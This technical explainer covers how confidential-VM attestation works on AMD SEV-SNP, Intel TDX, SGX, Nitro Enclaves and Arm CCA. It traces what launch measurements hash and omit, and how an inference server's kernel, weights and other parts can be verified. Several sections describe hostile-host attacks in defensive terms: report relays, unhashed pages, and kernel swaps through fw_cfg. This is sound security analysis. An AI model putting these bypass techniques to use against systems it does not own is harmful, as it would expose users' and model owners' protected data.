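# What launch measurements in TEE attestation reports omit

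## How a confidential VM starts and what it can prove

A confidential virtual machine (VM) is a virtual machine whose memory and registers the processor protects from whoever operates the computer. AMD's server processors offer this feature as SEV-SNP and Intel's as TDX, and the large cloud providers rent out machines of both kinds. Such a protected region is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but a program has to decrypt data to work on it, and the operator of an ordinary rented machine can read the data while it is decrypted.

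One of the main uses of confidential VMs is inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer requests. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes three parties to such a service. The model owner wants to keep the model's weights secret, and the user wants to keep prompts and answers secret. The provider of the machines wants to assure both that it cannot see this data. The owner and user cannot rely on the provider's word alone, so the protected machine has to produce evidence about itself that an outsider can check. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) makes this check part of the definition of confidential computing, so a virtual machine with hardware-protected memory does not qualify unless someone verifies it remotely.

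### Guest and host

A hypervisor creates and runs virtual machines. It gives each one a share of processor time and physical memory, along with disks and network cards, many of which exist only in software. Normally it can also read and write all of a virtual machine's memory, so an administrator who controls the hypervisor can dump that memory and search it for keys.

SEV-SNP is designed to protect a VM even if the hypervisor is an attacker. As Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) describe in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, generates an encryption key for each confidential VM and passes it straight to the memory controller. The hypervisor never holds the key and sees only ciphertext, and the hardware detects attempts to swap or replay pages of memory. The hypervisor still controls when the VM runs and which devices it sees, and can pause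 or kill it at any time, so the design does not guarantee that a service stays up.

The software inside a confidential VM is called the guest, and everything the operator runs outside it (the hypervisor, the underlying operating system, the emulated devices) is the host. The host builds the VM and supplies the first code that the guest executes. Encrypting the VM's memory does little to protect a user if the host has loaded a program there that logs every prompt.

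### Hashes, reports and who checks them

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-384, which SEV-SNP uses for its measurements, produces 48 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A 48-byte hash can therefore identify megabytes of firmware, and anyone with a copy of the firmware can hash it and compare the two values.

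An attestation report is a hardware-signed statement, about a kilobyte long on SEV-SNP. It contains the launch measurement, a hash of the guest's initial memory and its layout. It also contains the versions of the chip's own firmware, some policy settings, such as whether the host may debug the guest, and 64 bytes of the guest's choice. The signing key is normally derived from secrets fused into the individual chip, and AMD publishes certificates that link the key to AMD.

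The IETF's *RFC 9334*, published in January 2023, defines the standard terms for this check. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, the verifier appraises the evidence, and the relying party decides what to do with the result. One program often does the last two jobs and is then usually just called the verifier. In an inference service, the check might run in the user's chat application, which sends no prompt until the check succeeds, or in the model owner's key server, which withholds the key to the weights until then. The verifier needs a reference value, which is the hash expected from a known piece of software.

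### One launch, step by step

AMD's firmware specification splits a launch into three commands that the hypervisor sends to the secure processor. The sequence below also includes the boot and the later exchange of evidence.

1. The hypervisor sends SNP_LAUNCH_START, and the secure processor opens a running hash.
2. The hypervisor sends SNP_LAUNCH_UPDATE, repeatedly, to place the initial pages in the guest's memory. The secure processor extends the running hash with each page. One special page holds keys with which the guest can later exchange private messages with the secure processor.
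3. The hypervisor sends SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH. The secure processor closes the hash and stores it as the launch measurement. Only now can the hypervisor start the guest.
4. The guest boots. Its firmware loads a kernel, the kernel unpacks a small temporary filesystem, and a script there mounts the real disk and starts the programs on it.
5. The guest generates a key pair and receives from the verifier a nonce, which is a random number meant for one use. It asks the secure processor for a report and puts the nonce and a hash of its public key into the 64 free bytes. The request travels through the hypervisor in encrypted form, so the hypervisor can drop it but can neither read nor alter it.
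6. The secure processor signs the report, and the guest sends it to the verifier along with the public key.
7. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates behind it. It then compares the launch measurement with its reference value, looks at the policy settings and firmware versions, and confirms that the 64 bytes match the nonce it sent and the key it received.

The specification uses a state machine to separate these stages. The secure processor accepts pages for measurement only while a guest is launching, and accepts report requests only from a running guest. The host therefore cannot add to the measurement after launch, and the guest cannot get a report before the measurement is final.

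The secure processor measures and starts hostile firmware just as it would good firmware, and the difference shows up only when somebody compares the hash with the expected value. AMD offers an optional safeguard called an identity block, in which the guest's owner signs the expected measurement in advance and the launch fails on a mismatch. But the hypervisor passes the block to the secure processor and could leave it out, so a verifier still has to check the report for a hash of the owner's key.

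Intel's TDX follows the same outline but uses different names and builds the hash differently. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a survey of confidential VMs in public clouds, describes the TDX report as also having room for 64 bytes chosen by the requester.

### Why the report carries a nonce and a key

Without a nonce, an attacker could record a genuine report and present it again long after the machine it described no longer existed. *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing* (Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg, 2024) tested the SEV-SNP machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud in March 2024 and found that a guest could get only a report that Azure had generated at boot and stored. The verifier could not put a nonce into that report, and so could not tell a live report from a replayed one without trusting Microsoft.

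A nonce alone does not prove that the client is connected to the VM that produced the report. Suppose an attacker has taken over a service's web address and certificate and set up their own server. When a client connects and sends a nonce, the attacker forwards it to the genuine confidential VM and passes the fresh, valid report back to the client. Every check succeeds, and the client encrypts its prompt to the attacker. The attacker reads the prompt, forwards it to the real service and returns the real answer, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, call this an endpoint-substitution relay. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also distinguishes weak designs, which bind only a nonce to the report, from robust ones, which also bind something specific to the connection, such as the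 server's certificate.

Including a hash of the guest's public key in the report closes the gap as long as the private key stays inside the guest. An attacker can still forward the report but cannot use the key it identifies. However, Gu and colleagues show that if a service binds its reports to one long-lived key and the private key leaks, an attacker who holds it can impersonate the service from ordinary hardware, even if the client requires a fresh nonce. Their system, TLSLatch, binds the report to new key material that the server generates for each connection.

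### What the launch measurement identifies

The launch measurement identifies the bytes the host placed in memory before the guest ran its first instruction. It does not show what the guest loaded later or whether any of the code is sound.

Much of a confidential VM's software loads after the launch measurement is taken. According to Eisoldt and colleagues, the measurement on SEV-SNP typically includes only the hash of the virtual firmware, which leaves out the operating system and the disk unless the deployer takes extra steps. This is partly for speed. Scopelliti and colleagues cite a study of AMD's technology in which hashing and encrypting even moderately large amounts of initial memory made boot times prohibitively long. They add that a large image is harder to rebuild bit for bit, which a verifier must do to calculate the reference value independently. Designers therefore measure a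 small first stage and rely on it to check the next. Many machines can then share one measurement while doing different work. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives the example of a cluster's worker machines, which are identical until the scheduler assigns them jobs.

The key exchange above is secure only if the verifier knows what software put the key in the report. Scopelliti and colleagues consider a verifier that checks only the firmware. The host starts a VM with the expected firmware but lets it load a malicious operating system, which requests a report with the attacker's public key in the free bytes. The hardware signs the report, the launch measurement matches, and the verifier opens an encrypted channel to a machine the attacker chose, which need not be a confidential VM. The protection, they write, is "basically the same as without attestation".

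A valid measurement does not show that the code is sound, since a backdoored image also produces one. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which proposes TEEs for services that route requests between AI models, argues that a hash identifies known-good code only when it can be traced to source that someone has audited and can reproducibly build. Closed software can't be checked this way, so the verifier can confirm only that something with a given hash is running, as Imamura (2026) writes in *Attestable Audit*. The measurement also stays the same if an attacker exploits a bug to break into the guest after launch. Once the bug is known, a verifier can use the measurement to reject the affected version.

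### Four levels of attestation

A common scale, from AL1 to AL4, describes how far up the software stack a verifier can see. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) uses it to discuss joint computation between parties who distrust each other. The scale comes from Scopelliti and colleagues, whose version differs slightly and also includes AL0 for no attestation.

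| Level | Thijsman and colleagues | Scopelliti and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | The processor and its security engine: a genuine device in a known configuration | A valid signature from the hardware maker, a fresh report, and acceptable platform versions, microcode included |
| AL2 | Platform firmware, including microcode, BIOS or UEFI, and the firmware that starts the guest | The guest's firmware, checked by comparing the launch measurement with a reference value |
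| AL3 | The guest's kernel | The boot chain up to the kernel, with its initial filesystem and its start-up options |
| AL4 | Everything else: system services, language runtimes, applications | The root filesystem, with the operating system's programs and the applications |

The older definitions are more useful for building a verifier because each one specifies a check to perform. They also show that the man-in-the-middle attack above occurs between AL2 and AL3.

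Thijsman and colleagues find that deployed attestation in its basic form sits mainly at AL1 and AL2 and covers only the state at launch. They did not survey deployments themselves, and they cite the 2024 study for the related point that tenants often see little of the code that actually runs. That study found that customers of Amazon, Microsoft and Google could all reach AL4 on SEV-SNP if they trusted software or measurements from the provider. Without that trust, Amazon's service reached AL2, Google's AL1 and Microsoft's AL0. Those results are more than two years old, and Google had already released a tool that might raise its score when the paper came out. But the difference between what a customer can verify alone and with the provider's help still matters.

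The scale also covers only the processor's side of the machine. Scopelliti and colleagues treat attesting attached devices as a step beyond AL4, but in AI inference an attached device does most of the computation.

### An inference server in twelve parts

As an example, a server answers chat requests with a 70-billion-parameter language model, whose weights take up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. The server runs in a confidential VM with a GPU that has its own protected mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this arrangement as two TEEs, with software in the VM decrypting each prompt and encrypting it again for the GPU. Twelve parts determine how the server treats a prompt.

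| Part | What it does | What a hostile replacement could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guest firmware | Runs first and loads the kernel | Load any kernel it likes |
| Kernel | Controls the guest's memory and devices | Read every prompt |
| Initrd | Small initial filesystem that prepares and mounts the real one | Mount a different disk |
| Command line | Text of options passed to the kernel at start | Turn off a security check |
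| Root filesystem | Holds the operating system's programs and libraries | Add a hidden login |
| Container | Packages the serving software with what it needs to run | Bring in altered libraries |
| Serving engine | Receives prompts and schedules them on the GPU | Write prompts to a log |
| GPU firmware | Runs on the GPU's own controllers | Weaken the GPU's isolation |
| GPU driver | Passes data and work from the guest to the GPU | Copy data somewhere else |
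| GPU kernels | Small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU (no relation to the operating system's kernel) | Change the model's output |
| Weights, 140 GB | The numbers that make up the model | Substitute a cheaper or sabotaged model |
| System prompt | The operator's instructions, placed ahead of each conversation | Steer the answers |

The test for each part is to replace it, restart the server and check whether the attestation report changes. The change may appear in the launch measurement or in another field. If the report stays the same, the server may still refuse to start, because code that the hardware measured holds the part's expected hash and rejects anything else. Such a part is indirectly measured, which can be as good as a changed report for a verifier who has examined the measured code. Otherwise, the server runs with the same report as before, and nobody outside can detect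 the replacement. The result for a given part can differ between two servers with the same processor and the same twelve parts, because much depends on how the deployer set up the boot.

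## What each platform hashes at launch

Replacing a part of the server changes the launch measurement only if the host loaded that part into the guest's initial memory and the platform hashed its contents. AMD, Intel and Arm all let the host load pages into this memory so that the platform hashes the pages' addresses but not their contents.

### The SEV-SNP chain

The running hash that AMD's secure processor extends during a launch starts as 48 zero bytes. For each page, the secure processor fills in a 112-byte record, and the SHA-384 hash of that record becomes the new running hash. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) calls the record PAGE_INFO and gives this layout:

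| Bytes | Content |
| --- | --- |
| 48 | The running hash so far |
| 48 | SHA-384 hash of the page's content, or zeros |
| 2 | Length of the record |
| 1 | Page type |
| 1 | A flag for pages used in migrating guests between machines |
| 4 | Access permissions |
| 8 | Guest physical address, which is where the guest will find the page |

The permissions are for an optional feature that divides a guest into four privilege levels, from 0 (the most powerful) to 3. The record holds the read, write and execute permissions of levels 1 to 3, and the byte for level 0 is always zero.

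Each record contains the previous hash, so the final value depends on the whole sequence. Asad and colleagues point out that loading the same code at another address or in another order gives a different measurement. Changing one byte in a page changes the measurement for only two of AMD's six page types, although Asad and colleagues write that it does so for any page.

| Page type | What the page holds | What goes into the content field |
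| --- | --- | --- |
| NORMAL | Code and data, such as the guest firmware | Hash of the content |
| VMSA | The initial registers of a virtual processor | Hash of the content, with two clock fields treated as zero |
| ZERO | Zeros | Zeros |
| UNMEASURED | Whatever the host put there | Zeros |
| SECRETS | Keys for talking to the secure processor | Zeros |
| CPUID | The host's description of the processor's features | Zeros |

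ZERO and UNMEASURED pages have the same value in the content field. The secure processor fills a ZERO page with zeros, so a verifier who knows the type also knows the content. For an UNMEASURED page, however, it encrypts whatever bytes the host supplied. The type field differs between the two, so a host can't swap one for the other without changing the measurement.

The SECRETS page must stay out of the hash because it contains fresh random keys, which would give every launch a different measurement. The hash therefore also omits 16 bytes on that page that the hypervisor supplies to tell the guest's operating system about workarounds it may need. The secure processor checks the CPUID page for insecure values but leaves its content out of the hash, as *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* in the Linux kernel documentation also notes.

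A hypervisor can add memory in pages of 4 KB or 2 MB. The secure processor treats a 2 MB page as 512 consecutive 4 KB pages, so the page size doesn't affect the launch measurement.

The launch measurement does not cover the guest's policy, which the hypervisor passes to the secure processor when the launch begins, or the host-data field, 32 bytes that the hypervisor may supply when the launch ends. Both appear elsewhere in the attestation report. Two guests with identical pages therefore have identical launch measurements, and a verifier who compares only the measurement would accept both, even if one guest's policy lets the host debug it and read its memory.

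### A worked example with three pages

Take a toy guest with three initial pages:

- P1 is a normal page of firmware code at address 0x1000.
- P2 is an unmeasured page at address 0x2000.
- P3 is the VMSA page of the guest's only virtual processor.

Anyone can repeat the secure processor's calculation in ordinary software. *sev 7.1.0* on docs.rs, an open-source library, does so in a few dozen lines, and assigns every VMSA page the same address, 0xFFFFFFFFF000. Let H be SHA-384, Z be 48 zero bytes and ‖ mean joining two strings of bytes. M1, M2 and M3 are the last 16 bytes of the three records, from the length to the address. The running hash then goes through four values, D0 to D3:

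```
D0 = Z
D1 = H( D0 ‖ H(P1) ‖ M1 )
D2 = H( D1 ‖ Z     ‖ M2 )
D3 = H( D2 ‖ H(P3) ‖ M3 )
```

D3 is the launch measurement. With the extra privilege levels switched off, the 16-byte endings look like this in hexadecimal, with the lowest byte of each number first:

```
      length  type  flag  permissions   address
M1 =  70 00   01    00    00 00 00 00   00 10 00 00 00 00 00 00
M2 =  70 00   04    00    00 00 00 00   00 20 00 00 00 00 00 00
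M3 =  70 00   02    00    00 00 00 00   00 F0 FF FF FF FF 00 00
```

If the host flips one bit of P1, H(P1) becomes an unrelated value, which changes D1 and therefore D2 and D3. If the host instead overwrites all 4,096 bytes of P2, D3 stays the same, because the formulas include P2's type and address (in M2) but not its contents.

The host still can't hide the page. If it moves P2 to address 0x3000, M2 changes. If it loads the same bytes as a normal page, the type in M2 changes from 04 to 01 and a real hash replaces the zeros. If it drops the page, the chain loses a step. Each of these changes D3.

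The effect of the unhashed content depends on the code in P1. If that code clears P2 before using it, anything the host put there has no effect. But if the code jumps into P2 or reads settings from it, the host controls part of the guest's behaviour while the measurement still matches its reference value. A verifier has to examine the firmware to find out what the code does.

The chain also lets a verifier split the calculation. Someone who has D2 can compute D3 for any VMSA page without a copy of P1. virtee's *sev-snp-measure*, a tool that predicts SEV-SNP measurements, can hash the guest firmware on one machine and continue from the intermediate value on another.

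### Initial registers and the number of virtual processors

The VMSA, or VM save area, stores a virtual processor's registers while that processor is not running. The first VMSA sets the instruction pointer, which determines the first instruction the guest executes. If the measurement left out the VMSA, a host could load genuine firmware and start it partway through, skipping a security check.

KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, adds one VMSA page for each virtual processor. Because these pages are hashed, a guest with eight virtual processors has a different launch measurement from one with sixteen, even if their software is identical.

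The measurement also depends on the guest's processor type. QEMU, which works with KVM to set up virtual machines and emulate their devices, puts a code for that type in one of the initial registers. virtee warns that starting the same guest with a different type therefore changes the measurement. The tool also has separate settings for QEMU and Amazon's EC2 cloud.

Another VMSA field lists the enabled SEV features, and upgrading the host's kernel can change this field, and therefore the measurement, even if nothing in the guest changes. Before Linux 6.6, virtee's tool assumed a value of 0x1 for the field. After that release, the tool's default became 0x21 because KVM had begun to enable a feature called DebugSwap.

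In June 2026 the kernel developer Jörg Rödel (2026) proposed a change to KVM that would stop the launch measurement from depending on the number of virtual processors. The program launching the guest would supply a single VMSA page for the first virtual processor, and KVM would create none for the others. Rödel pointed out that KVM's extra pages serve no purpose on SEV-SNP, because both EDK2, the project behind the OVMF guest firmware, and the Linux kernel create their own VMSAs for the remaining processors. He also wanted to support IGVM, a file format for initial guest images. Anyone should be able to derive the launch measurement from an IGVM file and the target platform alone, but the pages KVM adds prevent this.

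Sean Christopherson (2026), who helps maintain KVM, objected to letting anything other than the host kernel set up a VMSA. In Christopherson's view, KVM is already required to keep the measurement the same across kernel versions, and better tests are the right response to past breakages. Asked for examples of breakages, Rödel named KVM's changes to the SEV features field, and Christopherson later conceded that it had taken KVM's developers "a few times to learn our lesson". Another version of the patch would let the launching program supply several VMSA pages.

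A verifier cannot conclude from a mismatch on SEV-SNP that anyone tampered with the guest's software. A service that runs one image on several sizes of machine needs a reference value for each size, and perhaps for each processor type and feature set.

### TDX separates adding a page from hashing it

On Intel's platform, a piece of Intel software called the TDX module does the job of AMD's secure processor. It runs on the main processor in a mode that the host can't enter. It builds a SHA-384 launch measurement that Intel calls MRTD. Intel (2025) describes four operations in the module's base specification:

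1. TDH.MNG.INIT starts the hash.
2. TDH.MEM.PAGE.ADD puts a page into the guest and adds the page's address to the hash.
3. TDH.MR.EXTEND adds 256 bytes of a page's content to the hash, together with their address. A whole 4 KB page takes 16 of these calls.
4. TDH.MR.FINALIZE completes the hash. Any later attempt to add or hash a page in this way fails.

The host does not have to follow the second operation with the third. Intel explicitly allows a loader to leave a page's content unhashed if the guest's own code will wipe and initialise the page. In the three-page example, the host would add P1 and hash it with 16 calls, but would add P2 without hashing it, so P2's content would again have no effect on the result. The host can choose what to hash more finely than on AMD's platform, since a loader could hash some 256-byte pieces of a page and leave out the rest.

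A hostile host cannot use this freedom to get altered firmware accepted by a careful verifier, because the verifier calculates the reference value from an expected series of calls, and omitting one changes the MRTD. The risk comes from pages that the expected series itself leaves unhashed. As with AMD's UNMEASURED pages, the guest's safety then depends on how its measured code handles those pages.

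MRTD does not depend on the number of virtual processors, because the TDX module keeps each processor's state in control pages, which Intel excludes from the measurement. The host still cannot choose where execution begins, because the module sets the initial registers itself, except for one value that the host passes in. Intel's design avoids the problem that Rödel tried to fix in KVM.

A TDX guest's security settings, including whether the host may debug it, are in the report's separate ATTRIBUTES field. A verifier has to check this field in addition to MRTD, just as it has to check the policy field on AMD. The report also contains four runtime registers (RTMRs), which start at zero and are extended by the guest as it loads more software.

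On both platforms, the initial pages are a small part of the guest's memory. OVMF takes up a few megabytes, while an inference server may have hundreds of gigabytes. The host assigns most of that memory after launch, and the guest must accept each page before using it. The launch measurement includes none of these pages, so it can't cover the 140 GB of weights in the example server.

### SGX enclaves, Nitro Enclaves and Arm realms

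SGX, an older Intel technology, protects part of a single program, called an enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine. The enclave's launch measurement, MRENCLAVE, is a SHA-256 hash built in a similar way to TDX's. The processor instruction ECREATE starts the hash with the enclave's size. EADD then adds each page's position, type and permissions, EEXTEND adds 256 bytes of content, and EINIT closes the hash. A loader can use EADD on a page without ever using EEXTEND on it, which leaves the page's contents out of the hash. The initial image also has a control page for each thread that can run in the enclave, and this page fixes the address where the thread enters.

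SGX differs more in what the initial image normally contains. A developer who writes an application for SGX puts the application's protected code in the enclave, so MRENCLAVE covers it directly. Coverage is less direct with tools that run unmodified Linux programs in enclaves. Gramine, for example, starts an enclave containing its own loader and a manifest, which lists hashes of the files the program may use. The loader then reads in the program and checks it against the manifest. Because MRENCLAVE covers the manifest, it measures the program indirectly.

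Nitro Enclaves, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, are small virtual machines that a customer splits off from a rented machine, known as the parent instance. AWS's hypervisor isolates and measures them, so a verifier has to trust AWS itself. The build tool packs a container, a Linux kernel and some startup files into one image file. It then prints three SHA-384 hashes:

- PCR0 covers the image file as a whole.
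- PCR1 covers the kernel and startup files.
- PCR2 covers the application.

A Nitro enclave has no disk or network card, so everything it starts with must be in that file. If the example server's serving engine ran in such an enclave, replacing the engine would change PCR0 and PCR2. The hashes don't depend on the number of virtual processors, because the tool prints them before anyone chooses that number. PCR3 identifies the access role that the customer assigned to the parent instance, and PCR4 identifies the instance itself. If an operator starts the enclave in debug mode, all of these values are zeros in its attestation document, and a verifier expecting the printed hashes will reject it.

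Even when the image includes the application, the launch measurement does not cover what arrives later. A Nitro enclave can fetch weights, settings or code over its local connection to the parent instance, and an SGX enclave can read data from the unprotected part of its program. In both cases, the measured code has to check what it receives.

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which protects virtual machines called realms, handles content more like AMD does. A trusted component called the Realm Management Monitor builds the Realm Initial Measurement using SHA-256 or SHA-512. The measurement starts as a hash of configuration values such as the size of the realm's address space. For every page the host loads, the monitor adds a record containing the page's address and the previous measurement. The record also contains a hash of the page's content if the host sets a flag requesting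 one, and zeros otherwise. The monitor also adds the initial registers of any virtual processor the host creates in a runnable state.

Within these rules, the deployer decides what the launch measurement covers. A confidential VM can match the coverage of a Nitro enclave if its deployer packs the application into the initrd and includes the initrd in the launch measurement. More often, the first image contains only the guest firmware.

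### What Google Cloud's measurements contain

Google Cloud's standard machines use the firmware-only approach. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents*, the SEV-SNP launch measurement covers the content of the guest firmware and one VMSA page per virtual processor, hashed in order. It also records the structure, but not the contents, of the SECRETS page, the CPUID page, and a block of memory that the guest firmware needs the hypervisor to prepare before the machine can start.

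The list contains no bootloader, kernel, command line or disk. Of the example inference server's twelve parts, only the guest firmware would change this measurement if replaced.

Google's TDX machines have an equally narrow launch measurement, with only the guest firmware in MRTD. But the TDX report also includes the runtime registers, and Google lists the bootloader under the second and the kernel and its command line under the third. An SEV-SNP report has no such registers, so it cannot identify the kernel as a TDX report can, even when both machines use the same disk image. SEV-SNP customers can get similar measurements from a virtual TPM, an emulated version of the security chip that records what a computer boots, but Google classes these as attested by software instead of hardware.

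The table below compares only the launch measurements. "Recorded without content" means that the platform records that an item is present, usually by its address, but does not hash its contents. Some items in the last column, such as security settings, appear in other fields of the report.

| Platform and measurement | Content hashed | Recorded without content | Absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
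| AMD SEV-SNP, launch measurement | Normal pages and VMSA pages, the latter usually one per virtual processor | ZERO, UNMEASURED, SECRETS and CPUID pages | Guest policy, host-data field, memory added after launch, software loaded later |
| Intel TDX, MRTD | Each 256-byte piece that the host passes to TDH.MR.EXTEND | Pages that the host adds without hashing | Number of virtual processors, security settings, host-data fields, memory added after launch, software loaded later |
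| Intel SGX, MRENCLAVE | Each 256-byte piece that the loader passes to EEXTEND, normally including the application | Pages that the loader adds without hashing | The unprotected part of the program, files and data read later |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves, PCR0 to PCR2 | Kernel, startup files and application | None | Number of virtual processors, software on the parent instance, anything received from it later |
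| Arm CCA, Realm Initial Measurement | Configuration values, pages flagged for hashing, initial registers of processors created ready to run | Pages loaded without the flag | Host-data field, software loaded later |

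## Measuring the kernel, initrd and command line

When the launch measurement covers only the guest firmware, the host can swap in a kernel that copies every prompt to a log without changing the measurement. *SNPGuard* (2024), an open-source tool for attesting SEV-SNP machines, extends the measurement to the kernel and initrd, so swapping the kernel changes it.

The gap also exists when QEMU starts a kernel directly, without a bootloader. The operator specifies the kernel, initrd and command line with -kernel, -initrd and -append. QEMU provides them through an emulated device, fw_cfg, instead of copying them into the guest's initial memory. The firmware fetches them once the guest is running, after the secure processor has completed the launch measurement. Murik and Franke point out in *Securing Linux VM boot with AMD SEV measurement* that a host can therefore pair the expected firmware with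 a malicious kernel.

### Measured direct boot

The two IBM engineers' solution, which QEMU and the OVMF firmware adopted in 2021, adds hashes of the three items to the initial memory. The boot then goes as follows:

1. The operator starts QEMU with the kernel, initrd and command line, and sets kernel-hashes=on.
2. QEMU calculates a SHA-256 hash of each. For the command line it includes the zero byte that ends the text, as Murik (2021), in *sev/i386*, specifies.
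3. QEMU writes the hashes into a table, in an area of memory that the firmware image sets aside for it.
4. The secure processor measures the firmware and the table, and the guest starts.
5. The firmware fetches each item from fw_cfg into the guest's memory, hashes its copy and compares the result with the table.
6. If all three match, the firmware starts the kernel. If one does not, the firmware enters an endless loop and the guest never gets further.

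The table has an 18-byte header and three 50-byte entries, one each for the kernel, initrd and command line. Each entry holds a 16-byte identifier, a 2-byte length and the 32-byte hash. The total is 168 bytes, which QEMU pads to 176.

The table keeps the launch fast. A kernel and initrd totaling 60 MB fill 15,360 pages of 4 KB, and the secure processor would otherwise process each one. With the table, it processes one extra page, and the main processor hashes the files later. The launch measurement then covers the kernel, initrd and command line indirectly, through their hashes in the table.

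### Attacks on the hash table

Murik and Franke consider three attacks. In the first, the host gives QEMU the wrong kernel, initrd or command line. QEMU hashes what it receives, so the table changes and the verifier sees an unexpected launch measurement. In the second, the host replaces the firmware with a version that skips the comparison. The secure processor also hashes the firmware, so this changes the measurement too.

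In the third attack, a hostile host can modify QEMU to write the table of expected hashes but serve a different kernel through fw_cfg. The launch measurement still matches its reference value, and only the firmware's check of the kernel against the table stops the boot. A verifier therefore needs to know that the firmware used to compute the reference value performs this check correctly.

In the original version of the check, which Murik (2021) submitted in *OvmfPkg*, the firmware refused to load the kernel if a hash was missing or didn't match. The later code in QEMU (2021) halts on a mismatch but accepts a file if the table has no entry for it. A host can't use this against a verifier who expects all three entries, because removing one changes the measured page. But if the deployer calculated the reference value from a table that held only the kernel's hash, the host could choose any command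 line.

In a fourth attack, the host uses its control of the fw_cfg device to make the fetch fail. Older firmware then moved on to its next boot option. The measurement still matched because the table was intact, even though the guest had not started the kernel that the table described. In April 2024, Tobin Feldman-Fitzthum of IBM wrote a patch that makes the firmware halt instead. Older branches can lack this patch. Jia (2026), in *ovmf*, was still proposing in April 2026 to add it to a release of Yocto, a toolkit for building custom Linux systems.

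The host can read the kernel, initrd and command line, so they must not contain secrets. Murik and Franke recommend storing a kernel or initrd that has to stay confidential on an encrypted disk.

### The hash page on SEV-SNP

The 2021 design was for AMD's SEV and SEV-ES, which preceded SEV-SNP. According to QEMU's *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)*, their digest of the initial memory is a single SHA-256 hash over the firmware, the padded table and, on SEV-ES, the initial registers. QEMU could add the 176-byte table to this input without specifying the contents of the memory around it.

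SEV-SNP measures whole 4 KB pages, so every byte around the table affects the measurement. In *i386/sev* (Murik, 2024), QEMU clears the entire page, writes the table into its position and submits the page for measurement and encryption. The rest of the page used to be for secrets that the guest's owner injected at launch, but SEV-SNP does not support injecting them that way.

If the operator switches hashing off, QEMU submits the same address as a ZERO page. In the notation of the three-page example, with D for the running hash before this step and M for the record's last 16 bytes, the two cases are:

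```
hashing on:    H( D ‖ H(page with table) ‖ M, page type 01 )
hashing off:   H( D ‖ Z                  ‖ M, page type 03 )
```

The results differ even if the firmware is identical. A verifier who expects the table will notice that it is missing.

### Secure Boot and unified kernel images

Secure Boot already let PCs check a kernel before starting it. The firmware runs a program only if a trusted key signed it or its hash is on an approved list. Laszlo Ersek, who reviewed the 2021 patches for OVMF, asked why confidential VMs needed new code for much the same job. Bottomley (2021), in *Measured SEV boot with kernel/initrd/cmdline*, replied that Secure Boot checked neither the initrd nor the command line, and that measuring the command line was essential because of what it can do to a booting kernel. The list of trusted keys would also need storage that the host could not alter, and adding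 a few hashes was much simpler.

A unified kernel image (UKI) packs the kernel, the initrd, the command line and a small loader into one program that UEFI firmware can start, so one signature or hash covers all of them. *AMD SEV-SNP Expected Launch Measurement Verification*, by the hosting company Onidel, recommends UKIs because a hypervisor could otherwise alter the initrd or command line without changing the kernel binary. The table of kernel, initrd and command line hashes already prevents that. The main advantage of a UKI is that the deployer has only one file to build, sign and publish. With separate files, the deployer can change a kernel option without rebuilding an image.

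Measured direct boot also works with UKIs. Customers of the hosting company VPSBG upload a UKI, which QEMU receives through the -kernel option and hashes like any other kernel. QEMU's table still has an entry for a separately passed command line, so the verifier also needs that command line, even if it is empty.

Relying on Secure Boot alone for a directly booted kernel was unsafe until recently. *analyzing cve 2025 2296* (2025) explains that QEMU used to write boot information into the kernel's header, which broke the kernel's signature. OVMF rejected the altered kernel, then fell back to an older loading method that didn't check signatures. The article rates the impact as limited, partly because a guest has to trust its host anyway. That is true of ordinary virtual machines, but a confidential VM is supposed to withstand a hostile host, and this flaw let the host choose the kernel. The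 hash table would still have detected the substitution, because OVMF checks the files against it when fetching them, before picking a loading method. QEMU 10.0 can supply an unmodified kernel, and OVMF stopped using the old method in confidential VMs with its November 2025 release (edk2-stable202511).

### A file that describes the whole initial state

IGVM, the file format that Rödel wanted KVM to support fully, lists the pages that go into a guest's memory at launch, with the address and type of each. It can also set the initial registers. Rödel's argument that anyone can calculate the launch measurement from the file is also the main argument for IGVM in QEMU's *Independent Guest Virtual Machine (IGVM) support*. With a traditional firmware image, the hypervisor has to work out part of the layout from metadata in the image.

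The deployer decides how much the measurement covers, and can put just the firmware in the IGVM file or add a complete UKI. If the UKI's pages are marked as measured, the secure processor hashes the kernel directly and no table is necessary, but the launch is slower. IGVM also has parameters, through which the host passes values such as the number of processors. The measurement records that a parameter is present but omits its value, so a kernel hash has to go in an ordinary measured page.

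*edk2 goes igvm* (2026) proposes a compromise that avoids the slow launch. The IGVM file contains the firmware and the Secure Boot keys, both measured, while the UKI stays outside and Secure Boot checks it. This also meets Bottomley's objection about storing the keys. The deployer has two ways to approve a kernel:

- Include Microsoft's certificates and a small signed program called shim, which then accepts kernels that the Linux distribution has signed. The deployer can update the kernel without changing the launch measurement. But the host can then pick any kernel with an accepted signature, including an old one with known bugs, unless the configuration also revokes it.
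- Include the hash of one particular UKI. The host then has no choice of kernel, just as with QEMU's hash table, and each update changes the launch measurement.

For an inference service that wants to tell users exactly what it runs, only the second option identifies the kernel through the launch measurement.

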